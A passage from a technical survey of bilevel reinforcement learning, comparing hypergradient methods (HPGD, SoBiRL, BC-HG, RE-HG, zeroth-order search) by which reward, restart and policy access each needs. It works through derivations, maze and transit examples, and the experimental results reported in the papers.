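A designer who does not control the agent's training can only set a reward, wait for the agent to learn, and observe its behaviour. These observations can be enough to estimate the hypergradient if the agent's objective includes an entropy bonus and the designer knows the reward and the temperature. The agent's best response is then a softmax, which the designer can differentiate directly instead of differentiating through the training.

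### The derivative of the best response

With the entropy bonus included, the optimal value of a state is $V^*(s)=\tau\log\sum_b\exp(Q^*(s,b)/\tau)$. The softmax policy therefore satisfies $\log\pi^*(a|s)=(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\tau$. The difference $A^*=Q^*-V^*$ is the action's advantage. Differentiating both sides with respect to the reward parameters gives the rule from the background section:

$$\frac{d\pi^*(a|s)}{dx}=\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\tau}\,\partial_xA^*(s,a)$$

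This still leaves the derivative of the advantage. Differentiating the formula for $V^*$ gives $\partial_xV^*(s)=\sum_b\pi^*(b|s)\,\partial_xQ^*(s,b)$, the average of $\partial_xQ^*$ over the agent's own choices. Since $Q^*(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state,

$$\partial_xQ^*(s,a)=\partial_xr_x(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\partial_xV^*(s')\big]$$

This is the usual equation for the value of a policy, with $\partial_xr_x$ in place of the reward. Its solution is an ordinary discounted sum along the agent's trajectories:

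$$\partial_xQ^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\partial_xr_x(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big]$$

The designer can estimate the hypergradient by summing $\partial_xr_x$ along the agent's trajectories, without inverting a Hessian. Yang and colleagues reach the same result by treating $V^*$ as the fixed point of a map that shrinks errors by a factor of $\gamma$. Their derivation uses the inverse of $I-\gamma P$, where $P$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy. This matrix is invertible whenever $\gamma$ is below 1, but the Hessian in the earlier methods may not be.

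Suppose $x$ is a bonus for entering one cell of a maze. Then $\partial_xr_x$ is 1 when the agent enters the cell and 0 otherwise, so $\partial_xQ^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of future visits to that cell. At a junction, the agent turns left or right with equal probability. The expected number of discounted visits is 0.8 after turning left and 0.2 after turning right, an average of 0.5. The derivative of the advantage of turning left is therefore $0.8-0.5=0.3$. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of turning left rises at a rate of $0.5\times0.3/0.5=0.3$ per unit of bonus.

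Any part of the reward that doesn't depend on $x$ contributes nothing to $\partial_xr_x$ and affects the hypergradient only through the agent's behaviour. If the designer also changes how the environment moves between states, the hypergradient has an extra term containing the agent's value function, so the designer needs to know the whole reward.

If the designer's objective is a discounted sum of a reward $\bar r_x$, and $\bar Q(s,a)$ is the designer's expected total after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the hypergradient is

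$$\frac{dF}{dx}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(\underbrace{\partial_x\bar r_x(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\partial_xA^*(s_t,a_t)\,\bar Q(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{influence}}\Big)\Big]$$

Thoma and colleagues state this result for a designer who minimises a loss, but their printed formula omits the minus sign that the loss requires. Their algorithm subtracts the gradient, so an implementation that copies both the formula and the algorithm would lower the designer's return.

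### Hyper Policy Gradient Descent

Thoma and colleagues' algorithm, Hyper Policy Gradient Descent (HPGD), replaces each expectation with samples. For a designer who changes only the reward and cares about a discounted return, one round goes as follows:

1. Announce the reward and let the agent train by whatever method it uses.
2. Run the agent from its usual starting point, stopping after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. Call the final state and action $s$ and $a$.
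3. Let the run continue for a random number of steps and add up the designer's reward, suitably discounted, to estimate $\bar Q(s,a)$.
4. Start the agent twice more from $s$, once with $a$ as its first action and once with a fresh choice. Add up $\partial_xr_x$ along each run, stopping at random as before. The difference between the sums estimates $\partial_xA^*(s,a)$.
5. Multiply the estimates from steps 3 and 4, divide by $\tau(1-\gamma)$, add the direct part, and move the reward one step.

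The random stopping replaces the discount. A run reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so an undiscounted sum over a run of random length has the same expectation as a discounted sum over an infinite run. With $\gamma=0.99$, a run lasts 100 steps on average.

The estimates are unbiased for the agent that the designer observes, but they can be very noisy. In the two-action example, at a bonus of 1 and a temperature of 0.5, each pair of decisions gives an estimated influence of either 2 or 0, and the average is 0.5. Reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes about 300 pairs, whereas the penalty method needed 20,000 decisions per policy at $\lambda=10$ with independent samples. Estimation is harder for longer tasks and lower temperatures. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a temperature of 0.001, step 5 multiplies the product by 100,000.

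Real agents stop training before they reach the exact best response. Thoma and colleagues therefore assume a trajectory oracle, which supplies runs of a policy whose action probabilities differ from the best response by at most $\delta$ in root-mean-square terms. They prove that after $T$ reward updates with step size $\alpha$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\frac{dF}{dx}\Big\|^2=O\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha T}+\delta+\alpha\Big)$$

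The first term reflects how far the initial reward was from the best one, the second comes from the agent's unfinished training, and the third from sampling noise. Making both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ gives a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. Halving the size of the hypergradient then takes sixteen times as many updates, compared with four times for methods that compute it exactly.

The agent must also train more precisely as $T$ grows. For 10,000 updates, $\delta$ has to be about 0.01, ignoring constants. Natural policy gradient and soft value iteration, which needs a model of the environment, reach that precision in a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\delta)$. Soft Q-learning, which learns from experience, needs on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\delta^2$ steps, or about 46,000 in every round.

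A designer who controls the agent's learning can avoid most of those steps. Thoma and colleagues write the hypergradient after a long training run as the hypergradient after a short one plus a series of corrections, each from a run about twice as long as the one before. Their variant, randomly truncated soft Q-learning, computes only one correction per round. It picks correction $k$ with probability $p_k$ proportional to $2^{-k}$ and divides it by $p_k$, so that the average equals the sum of the full series. If all the constants are 1, full training to a policy error of about 0.03 takes 10,240 steps, while the truncated version averages about 108.

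The bias stays the same, but the estimate is noisier because the rare long runs have large weights. To limit the noise, the method averages $2^k$ trajectories for correction $k$ and uses the same sampled action for both policies in the difference. The variance then grows only in proportion to the number of corrections.

### The Four Rooms and tax experiments

Thoma and colleagues tested HPGD in Four Rooms, a grid divided into four connected rooms. The agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 2/3 and in a random one otherwise. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, with a discount factor of 0.99. Two possible goals were each used half the time, and the designer had to choose one set of penalties for both.

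The designer wanted the agent to pass through a marked cell and could add penalties between −0.2 and 0 to the agent's reward. The designer received a reward of 1 for each visit to the cell. Whenever the agent reached a goal, the designer's reward fell by $\beta$ times the total size of the penalties. (The printed formula has the wrong sign here too, and would reward the designer for imposing penalties.) The shortest path to one goal already ran through the room with the marked cell, so small penalties could guide the agent. For the other goal, the designer had to block the shortest path completely, because partly blocking it reduced the designer's reward without diverting the agent.

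The table compares HPGD with two other methods by the designer's average score over ten random seeds. One, adaptive model design (AMD), calculates the exact hypergradient from full knowledge of the environment. The other, a zeroth-order method, compares only the designer's scores under slightly different rewards.

| Temperature | Cost weight $\beta$ | HPGD | AMD, exact gradient | Zeroth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
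| 0.001 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.003 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.003 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 0.003 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 0.005 | 3 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

In the first row, after about 5,000 updates, HPGD used the whole penalty budget and diverted the agent for both goals. AMD and the zeroth-order method used 38% and 26% of the budget and did not divert the agent for the harder goal. Thoma and colleagues say they chose this setting to show that HPGD can escape a local optimum. They also say that the three methods perform equally in most settings.

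That description slightly overstates HPGD's performance. AMD scored higher in five of the nine settings, by 0.03 to 0.12, and these gaps are several times the standard errors. HPGD beat AMD in two settings, by larger margins of 0.33 and 0.34. HPGD's standard error in the first row was 0.088, much higher than in any other row, so some of the ten runs probably never escaped.

Thoma and colleagues attribute the escapes to noise in the gradient, which can push the reward out of a poor local optimum, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Adding similar noise to AMD's exact gradient would test this explanation. If AMD then escaped too, a designer with a good model of the environment would have no reason to prefer HPGD. The results do show that HPGD can come close to the exact gradient without such a model.

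The tax experiment had continuous states and two groups of households, which chose how much to work and how much to spend on each of three goods. The designer set an income tax and a separate sales tax on each good. HPGD raised social welfare by about 25% and converged faster than the zeroth-order method, which eventually did equally well. HPGD also set a low tax on the households' favourite good and a high tax on their least favourite, while the zeroth-order method did not distinguish between the goods.

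### When the designer cannot restart the agent

HPGD's fourth step starts the agent twice from the same state. This is easy in a simulator, but a real household usually can't go back to last year's savings and make a different choice. Without restarts, the designer has to wait until the agent happens to visit the same state again and act differently, which may never happen in a large or continuous environment.

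Yang and colleagues' method, SoBiRL (soft bilevel reinforcement learning), doesn't remove the need for restarts. It extends the softmax derivative to objectives that score whole trajectories. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability changes at a rate equal to the sum of $\partial_xA^*/\tau$ over its steps. If $l(d;x)$ is the designer's score for a trajectory $d$, then

$$\frac{dF}{dx}=\mathbb{E}_{d\sim\pi^*}\Big[\partial_xl(d;x)+\frac{l(d;x)}{\tau}\sum_h\partial_xA^*(s_h,a_h)\Big]$$

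The score can also depend on several trajectories at once, as in a preference comparison, and the sum then covers the steps in all of them. For a designer who knows the environment's transitions, Yang and colleagues give a version that carries its value estimates over from one reward update to the next. The agent's values then need only a fixed number of updates per round, whatever the required accuracy of the final answer.

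The sampled version of SoBiRL assumes that the designer can start trajectories from any state with any first action. As written, it starts at least one from every combination in each round, or 416 in a grid with 104 cells and four actions. However, it needs fewer reward updates than HPGD. To reach a squared hypergradient of 0.01, ignoring constants, SoBiRL takes about 1,000 updates with 10,000 sampled trajectories or pairs each, whereas HPGD takes 10,000 updates with a few trajectories each. SoBiRL is therefore the better choice when retraining the agent takes a lot of compute and observing it takes little.

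Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for restarts with a method called BC-HG (Boltzmann covariance hypergradient). The awkward quantity in HPGD is $\partial_xA^*$, which compares what follows the agent's action with what follows an average action in the same state. BC-HG makes that comparison in the designer's values instead. In any given state, averaging over the agent's actions,

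$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[\bar Q\,\big(\partial_xQ^*-\mathbb{E}_a[\partial_xQ^*]\big)\big]=\mathbb{E}_a\big[\big(\bar Q-\mathbb{E}_a[\bar Q]\big)\,\partial_xQ^*\big]$$

Both sides equal the covariance between $\bar Q$ and $\partial_xQ^*$, so subtracting the average from either function gives the same result. Kudo and colleagues call $\bar Q-\mathbb{E}_a[\bar Q]$ the benefit of the action to the designer.

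Suppose that, at the junction in the maze, a left turn is worth 1 to the designer and a right turn 0. The average over the two turns is $0.5\times(1\times0.3)+0.5\times(0\times(-0.3))=0.15$ for HPGD and $0.5\times(0.5\times0.8)+0.5\times(-0.5\times0.2)=0.15$ for BC-HG. Dividing by the temperature of 0.5 gives an influence of 0.3 for both methods.

BC-HG can estimate $\partial_xQ^*$ from the rest of the trajectory the agent was already following. To estimate the benefit, the designer learns a value function $\bar Q$ from past trajectories and averages it over the agent's action probabilities. This function gives one number for each state and action. When HPGD can't restart the agent, it has to learn $\partial_xV^*$, which has one entry for every reward parameter and so becomes harder to learn as the reward gets more detailed.

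This method requires more access to the agent. Kudo and colleagues assume that the designer can read the agent's policy and value functions after training but cannot interfere with the training. According to their formula, a designer who changes only the reward needs only the policy, since the agent's value function appears only in the terms for changes to the environment. They suggest that a designer without this access could often estimate the policy and value functions from the agent's behaviour, but they leave this case to future work.

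| Method | Trajectories | Other requirements or limits |
|---|---|---|
| HPGD as proposed | Restarts from chosen states | Temperature |
| HPGD without restarts | Repeated visits to the same state with different actions | Temperature |
| HPGD with a learned gradient | Ordinary runs | Temperature; a learned function with one output per reward parameter |
| SoBiRL, sampled version | Restarts from every state and action | Temperature |
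| SoBiRL, first step only | Ordinary runs | Temperature; ignores the reward's later effects |
| BC-HG | Ordinary runs | Temperature; the agent's action probabilities |

The first-step version of SoBiRL approximates $\partial_xQ^*$ by keeping only the first term of its sum. This fails for any reward that depends only on the agent's current state, because that term is then the same for every action and the estimated influence is zero.

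Kudo and colleagues compared these methods in a version of Four Rooms with one goal, a batch size of 100 and ten random seeds. BC-HG consistently did best. The versions of HPGD without restarts generally got worse as the temperature fell from 0.005 to 0.001, because the agent seldom tried different actions in the same state. At 0.001 these versions ended up with no penalties, as did SoBiRL and a method that ignores the influence term. In the most informative comparison, BC-HG did better than a version of HPGD that differed from it only in which side of the identity it used, so the advantage came from the identity rather than from another part of the algorithm.

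In a second test, the designer chose eight insulation and airflow settings for a building whose heating and cooling units then minimised temperature deviations. BC-HG reached the best result in the fewest updates. Ignoring the influence term still led to steady improvement, because the designer and the agent had similar objectives. HPGD, which used a learned gradient, improved more slowly and sometimes got worse.

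The influence term matters more when the designer and the agent have conflicting interests. Kudo and colleagues also extended BC-HG to a designer who acts in the environment alongside the agent, and tested it in a small game. The designer benefits each time the agent visits a certain state, and can then reward or penalise the agent. The designer prefers to penalise, because the agent then returns sooner, but an agent that expects too many penalties stays away. With BC-HG, the designer rewarded the agent about 53% of the time, and the agent kept visiting. With the methods that lack the influence term, the designer rewarded the agent about 40% of the time, and the agent chose another route about half the time.

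### Choosing the temperature

Lowering the temperature $\tau$ makes the agent respond more strongly to changes in the reward only where it is nearly indifferent between actions, even though the softmax derivative contains a factor of $1/\tau$. In the two-action example at a temperature of 0.1, the influence term is 2.5 at a bonus of 1, where the agent is indifferent, but only 0.00045 at a bonus of zero.

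A sampled estimate is even less useful at zero. Each decision contributes a value of about 10 once in 22,000 times, and nothing otherwise. A designer who watches 100 decisions will almost always estimate the influence as exactly zero. More data would correct the estimate, but the designer would still stay at zero, because even the exact hypergradient leaves them there.

A higher temperature makes the influence detectable from further away but changes the problem. The last column of the table shows the result when the designer finds the best bonus for an agent at the given temperature and the agent then stops randomising.

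| Temperature | Influence at a bonus of 0 | Influence at a bonus of 1 | Best bonus | Designer's objective | Objective if the agent stops randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00045 | 2.5 | 1.39 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.210 | 0.5 | 2.03 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.25 | 1.96 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.118 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |

An agent that never randomises takes the desired action for any bonus above 1, so a bonus just above 1 would give the designer almost 0.80. At a temperature of 0.5, the designer offers about twice that bonus to overcome the agent's randomness. At a temperature of 2, the agent responds so weakly that the designer does best by offering no bonus. Once the randomness is removed, the agent then doesn't take the desired action, and the designer gets nothing.

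Starting from zero, the influence is largest, at 0.224, when the temperature is about 0.65. The two actions differ in value by 1, and multiplying all the rewards and the temperature by the same number doesn't change the agent's behaviour. A sensible starting temperature is therefore about two-thirds of the difference in value that the designer wants to overcome. In Four Rooms, with a discount of 0.99, each wasted step reduces the agent's future reward by about 1%. The temperatures in those experiments are only 0.001 to 0.005 because neighbouring actions differ little in value.

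Long tasks limit how high the temperature can go. With $|\mathcal A|$ actions and temperature $\tau$, an agent may give up as much as $\tau\log|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)$ of its ordinary reward in exchange for entropy bonuses. For four actions and a discount of 0.99, this maximum loss is 0.14 at a temperature of 0.001, 0.69 at 0.005, and 1.39 at 0.01, which is more than the reward of 1 for reaching a goal.

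A designer who can set the temperature should start with a high value and then lower it. In the two-action example, the hypergradient at zero is slightly positive at a temperature of 0.5, and following it leads to a bonus of 2.03. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 then makes the hypergradient negative, and the bonus falls to 1.39, the best value at that temperature. But the designer may not be able to set the temperature of an agent that trains itself.

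Low temperatures also require the agent to train more accurately. Suppose that at the best bonus the agent stops training early and takes the desired action 3 percentage points less often than it should. The correct influence is 0.2 at temperatures of both 0.5 and 0.1, but the estimate is wrong by 0.04 at 0.5 and by 0.28 at 0.1. Thoma and colleagues' bound on this bias grows in proportion to $1/\tau$ when the designer changes only the reward. When the designer also changes the environment, the bound contains the reciprocal of the smallest action probability, and this reciprocal can grow exponentially as the temperature falls.

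The designer must also know the temperature the agent uses. If the designer assumes 0.25 and the true value is 0.5, every estimate of the influence doubles. When the reward has no direct cost, this error only changes the size of the steps. In the bonus example, it leads the designer to a bonus of 2.44 instead of 2.03 and lowers the objective from 0.48 to 0.46. Assuming a temperature of 1 is worse, because the estimated influence at a bonus of zero is then 0.105, which is less than the cost of 0.2, so the designer never offers a bonus.

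## Working with an agent whose reward or learning rule is unknown

The methods in the last section assume that the designer knows the temperature and at least part of the agent's reward. But a transport authority that changes its timetable, for example, rarely knows how much passengers value arriving on time. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) proposes RE-HG, which infers the agent's reward from its behaviour. Zeroth-order search does not use the agent's reward and compares only the designer's scores under different settings. The table orders these and the earlier methods by the access they need, from most to least.

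| What the designer must have | Methods | What the designer must know about the agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's parameters and second derivatives | PARL, BARFI | All of it |
| Control of training | PBRL, PANDA, Saxena and colleagues | All of it |
| The trained agent's policy, plus its value function if the dynamics change | BC-HG | How it depends on $x$ |
| Restarts from chosen states | HPGD, SoBiRL | How it depends on $x$; for HPGD, all of it if the dynamics change |
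| Ordinary trajectories and a known reward | HPGD with a learned gradient | Same as HPGD |
| Ordinary trajectories and a simulator | RE-HG | Only which features it depends on |
| The designer's own score | Zeroth-order search | Nothing |

Some papers classify these methods differently. Thoma and colleagues list PARL and PBRL as agnostic about how the agent trains, but this is true only of the step in which the agent finds its best response, where any algorithm will do. PARL then needs the Hessian at the agent's parameters, and PBRL trains a second policy on a mixture of both objectives. Kudo and colleagues say in their abstract that BC-HG works "solely from interaction samples", but they assume that the designer can read the agent's policy and value functions.

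Among the earlier hypergradient methods, PARL and PBRL need the agent's true reward. If the designer changes only the reward, HPGD, SoBiRL and BC-HG need only the reward's derivative with respect to $x$. If the dynamics change, BC-HG uses the agent's value function instead of its reward. Kusaka and colleagues are therefore too strict when they list all these methods as needing the true reward. RE-HG needs a simulator or a model of the environment, which they acknowledge among its limitations, although they also describe it as working from trajectories alone.

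### Why an inferred reward can mislead the designer

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal, but usually many rewards fit. Suppose passengers choose between a train, which is on time with probability $x$, and a bus, which is on time half the time. They value arriving on time at 1 and arriving late at 0, and choose by a softmax with temperature 0.5. If $x = 0.8$, the train is worth 0.3 more to them than the bus, and 65% take it. Passengers who didn't care about punctuality but valued the train 0.3 more than the bus would make the same choices.

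The two explanations give different predictions when the operator changes $x$. If passengers value punctuality, the share taking the train rises at a rate of 0.46 per unit of $x$. If they merely like trains, that share doesn't change.

The two rewards differ by potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The potential is 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. Shaping adds the expected potential to a passenger's reward at boarding, 0.8 for the train and 0.5 for the bus, and subtracts the actual potential on arrival. These amounts cancel on average only while the train is on time 80% of the time. An inferred reward still includes the old boarding amounts after the timetable changes, so the boarding and arrival amounts no longer cancel.

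In general, suppose the designer changes only the probabilities $p_x(s'|s,a)$ of moving between states. The derivative that the influence term needs is then

$$\partial_xQ^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}V^*(s_{t+1})\,\partial_x\log p_x(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big]$$

An inferred reward that differs from the true one by a potential $\Phi$ has the value function $V^*-\Phi$. Using it adds an error of

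$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})\,\partial_x\log p_x(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big]$$

The agent's behaviour under one set of dynamics cannot determine $\Phi$, so this error can have any size and either sign. In the train example, the true derivative is 1 and the error is −1, so the designer sees no influence.

Kusaka and colleagues isolated this error in a two-state task where the agent's true reward was zero everywhere and the designer's best setting was 0.5. A designer who relied on a single inferred reward settled on a different value, while one who combined estimates from several settings reached 0.5.

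### Combining observations under different dynamics

A second timetable can separate the two explanations. If the train's punctuality falls to 50%, passengers who value punctuality split evenly between train and bus, while those who merely like trains still take them 65% of the time. Let $w_1$ be the liking for trains, $w_2$ the value of arriving on time, and $x$ the train's punctuality. The temperature times the log-odds of taking the train is then $w_1+w_2(x-0.5)$. The first timetable gives $w_1+0.3\,w_2=0.3$. If passengers split evenly under the second, $w_1=0$, so $w_2=1$.

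RE-HG extends this calculation to any reward of the form $r(s,a)=w^*\cdot\phi(s,a)$, where the designer knows the $d$ features $\phi$ but not their weights $w^*$. Let $\psi(s,a)$ be the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Let $C$ be the covariance of $\psi$ across the agent's choices in a state, averaged over the states it visits. Kusaka and colleagues prove that a weight vector $w$ explains the behaviour exactly when

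$$C\,(w-w^*)=0$$

The behaviour therefore gives no information about combinations of features that come out the same whichever action the agent takes. After several rounds with different dynamics, RE-HG combines the separate estimates $w_k$ by solving

$$\Big(\sum_kC_k\Big)\,\bar w=\sum_kC_k\,w_k$$

Since $C_kw_k=C_kw^*$ in every round, any error left in $\bar w$ must lie in the null space of every $C_k$. If the sum of these matrices has rank $d$, then $\bar w=w^*$. Rank $d-1$ is enough if changing the weights along the one undetermined direction adds the same constant to every reward, because that changes neither the behaviour nor the hypergradient. In the example, taking the train instead of the bus changes $\psi$ by $(1,\,0.3)$ under the first timetable and $(1,\,0)$ under the second. Each timetable gives a matrix of rank 1, and the sum of the two matrices has rank 2, which is enough for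 two features.

The designer's own updates change the dynamics, so they already provide some of the necessary variation, but it may not be enough. For example, an operator that changes only punctuality won't learn how much passengers dislike crowding if every service is equally crowded. If this is a concern, the designer can deliberately vary the settings in early rounds.

One round of RE-HG goes as follows:

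1. Set the dynamics and let the agent train.
2. Record its trajectories and infer a set of weights.
3. Combine them with the weights from earlier rounds.
4. Train a simulated stand-in for the agent on the combined reward.
5. Run the stand-in in a simulator, compute the hypergradient with BC-HG's formula and update the dynamics.

When there are few trajectories, sampling noise complicates the third step by giving small positive eigenvalues to directions in $C_k$ that should have an eigenvalue of zero, so the matrix appears to have full rank. RE-HG therefore sets eigenvalues below a threshold to 0 and the rest to 1 before adding the matrices. The convergence proof for changing dynamics covers a variant that computes each $C_k$ from separate or earlier data, but the implemented algorithm uses the same data for $C_k$ and $w_k$.

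The designer doesn't need to know the agent's temperature. Inverse reinforcement learning with the temperature fixed at 1 recovers the reward divided by the true temperature, and the influence term depends only on that ratio. The method does assume that the features and the agent's discount factor are known.

### If the designer changes only the reward

The bias does not arise in ordinary reward shaping, where the dynamics are fixed. The agent's value function enters the hypergradient only when the designer changes the dynamics (see the previous section), so errors in the value function do not affect the hypergradient here.

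The same holds for large changes. If an inferred reward differs from the true one by a potential-based term, adding the same bonus to both leaves that difference unchanged, so the best responses are still identical. A designer with a good inferred reward can therefore predict the response to a new bonus without resolving the ambiguity. The bias returns if the designer makes these predictions in a simulator whose dynamics differ from those of the agent's real environment, or uses a tool that changes the dynamics, such as the income tax in Thoma and colleagues' example.

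A designer who doesn't know the temperature can estimate it by changing a known bonus and observing how the agent's choices change. In the two-action example, the agent takes the desired action 12% of the time with no bonus and 50% of the time with a bonus of 1. The log-odds of that action rise from −2 to 0, or 2 per unit of bonus, so the temperature is 1/2.

### Tests of the inferred hypergradient

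Kusaka and colleagues compared RE-HG with a baseline that computes the exact hypergradient from the agent's true reward and the true dynamics. Their first experiment was a small game with three runs per method. The designer earned a point whenever the agent moved to a certain state. The agent's goal was to pass through that state to a further one, and the designer could block the agent, which reduced the agent's reward. Both RE-HG and the exact baseline learned to let the agent through. A method without the influence term learned to block the agent almost every time, so the agent took another route and the designer earned nothing. RE-HG's estimate of the reward was poor in states that the agent rarely visited, but this hardly affected the direction of the hypergradient.

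The second experiment used a harder version of Kudo and colleagues' building task, with eight zones, four heating and cooling units and sixteen settings for insulation and airflow. The agent's reward gave the most weight to the temperature of an office with no unit of its own. Kusaka and colleagues ran each method five times and clipped every gradient to a maximum length of 1. Before clipping, the hypergradient's length was about $10^7$ when they inferred the reward only once, about $10^3$ when they computed the hypergradient exactly, and about 10 with RE-HG. The single-estimate version had neither aggregation nor the eigenvalue threshold, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the reduction from $10^7$ to 10.

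RE-HG also earned a higher return than the exact baseline. Kusaka and colleagues then tried to improve the baseline in three ways, and the table gives the best result for each. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Method | Designer's average return |
|---|---|
| RE-HG | −129.6 |
| No influence term | −153.2 |
| Exact gradient, influence term scaled down | −154.2 |
| Exact gradient, other learning rates | −170.5 |
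| Exact gradient, rescaled to length 1 | −171.1 |

RE-HG achieved the higher return even though the baseline's hypergradient is exact by construction. Return depends on where a series of updates ends up, and a less accurate gradient can lead to a better local optimum. According to Kusaka and colleagues, the agent's strong concern for one office made the influence term so large that the rest of the gradient had little effect. For example, if the influence term has a length of 1,000 and the direct term a length of 1, limiting the gradient's total length to 1 shrinks the direct term to about 0.001, so the cost of insulation barely affects the update. RE-HG inferred a milder reward, which kept the two terms in better balance.

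Two further results support this explanation. When Kusaka and colleagues reduced the agent's concern for the office, the exact baseline improved significantly. Scaling down the influence term also helped, but the result was only about as good as leaving the term out. RE-HG's threshold changes the direction of the update by removing particular directions from the inferred reward, which a single scaling factor cannot do. A designer shouldn't rely on this side effect, because Kusaka and colleagues have no theoretical guarantee for it.

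The third experiment was a game with continuous states, again with three runs. The agent tried to hold an object at one position, and the designer tried to make it oscillate around another. RE-HG did about as well as the exact baseline, and their gradients pointed in nearly the same direction for most of training.

These results depend on having suitable features. In the building task, the agent's true reward included interactions between zones, and RE-HG still reached between −128.4 and −129.5 when its features left them out. This shows some tolerance for a wrong model, though the remaining features described each zone separately. Someone designing a reward for a less familiar agent may not know even the main features.

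### Zeroth-order search

Zeroth-order search needs no model of the agent. The designer retrains the agent on two slightly different rewards, as in the finite-difference check described earlier, but uses the difference in scores to choose the update. For a random direction $u$, the estimated hypergradient is

$$\hat g=\frac{F(x+\epsilon u)-F(x-\epsilon u)}{2\epsilon}\,u$$

Retraining the agent includes its response in the score, so the designer doesn't need to estimate the influence term separately. The designer also doesn't need to know the agent's reward, temperature or learning algorithm.

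This method needs more retraining than HPGD. Each estimate takes two training runs instead of one, and a random direction gives little information about the gradient when there are many parameters. If $u$ has independent standard normal components and there are $m$ parameters, the squared length of $\hat g$ is on average $m+2$ times that of the true gradient, even with noiseless scores, so the designer has to take correspondingly shorter steps. Changing the parameters one at a time avoids this noise but takes $2m$ training runs per update. That is 8 runs for four tax rates, 208 for a penalty on each of 104 cells, and 20,000 for a reward network with 10,000 parameters.

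One advantage is that the designer's score doesn't have to change smoothly with the reward. Suppose the two-action agent never randomises, so it takes the desired action only when the bonus exceeds 1. At a bonus of 0.8, the derivative is −0.2, because a tiny increase costs money and doesn't change the agent's action. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the designer compares a bonus of 1.3, which scores 0.74, with a bonus of 0.3, which scores −0.06, and gets a slope of +0.80. Following slopes estimated this way leads to a bonus of 1.5, which scores 0.70. Reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.1 then lowers the bonus to 1.1 and raises the score to 0.78. *Bi-ZOL* (2026) discusses this kind of smoothing for agents with constraints, whose responses can change abruptly when a different constraint starts to bind.

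Some "zeroth-order" methods need more than the designer's score. *Optimal Zeroth-Order Bilevel Optimization* (2025) and *ZOBA* (2026) avoid derivatives, but they use values of both the designer's objective and the agent's. *ZOBA* uses differences between nearby values of the agent's objective in place of its second derivatives. A designer who doesn't know the agent's reward cannot calculate the agent's values that both methods need.

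Zeroth-order search is a sensible first choice when there are only a few parameters and the agent trains quickly. With many parameters, a designer who changes only the reward can usually do better with HPGD or BC-HG. RE-HG is most useful when the designer changes the dynamics and has a simulator but doesn't know the agent's reward.

### Agents that make mistakes or are still learning

RE-HG's theory assumes that the agent has reached its best response. Kusaka and colleagues tested two departures from this assumption in the eight-zone building, with three runs for each setting. In one, the agent stopped its planning calculation early. Its behaviour was far from optimal at first but soon came close to optimal, and RE-HG's return stayed between about −127.6 and −127.9 in the settings they report.

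The other agent always reacted too weakly to temperature changes, by between 5% and 35%. RE-HG's return improved from −123.3 with the smallest shortfall to −99.7 with the largest, while the exact baseline stayed between about −154 and −152. This comparison favours RE-HG, because it inferred a reward that matched the agent's actual behaviour, while the baseline was given the agent's true reward but relied on the false assumption that the agent responded to it optimally. RE-HG's improvement across settings is also hard to interpret, because the designer's return includes a penalty for heating and cooling effort, which is smaller when the agent does less.

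An inferred reward can account for a consistent mistake, but slow learning can look like weak preferences. Suppose the train's punctuality falls from 80% to 50%, and the operator looks at the data when passengers' log-odds have moved only halfway to their new level. About 57% take the train at that point. The same calculation as before gives a liking for trains of 0.15 and a value of 0.5 for arriving on time, instead of 0 and 1. The operator would underestimate the long-run influence of punctuality by half. Waiting longer between changes, or checking that passengers' behaviour has stopped changing, would reduce this error.

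Alternatively, the designer can try to influence the agent's learning as it happens. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Jiachen Yang and colleagues (2020) let agents reward one another, and each agent learns which rewards to give by accounting for how those rewards affect the recipient's learning. The recipient doesn't need to have reached its best response, but the method requires a model of how the recipient learns. Like unrolling only a few updates, it can undervalue rewards that take effect slowly.

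All these methods also assume that the agent responds to the current reward without trying to affect the next one. A patient agent that understood the procedure might gain by misrepresenting its preferences. In the bonus example, if it behaved as though its preferred action were worth 2 instead of 1, the best bonus for the designer to offer would rise from 2.03 to 3.03. The agent would give up some reward while pretending, then collect a larger bonus afterwards.

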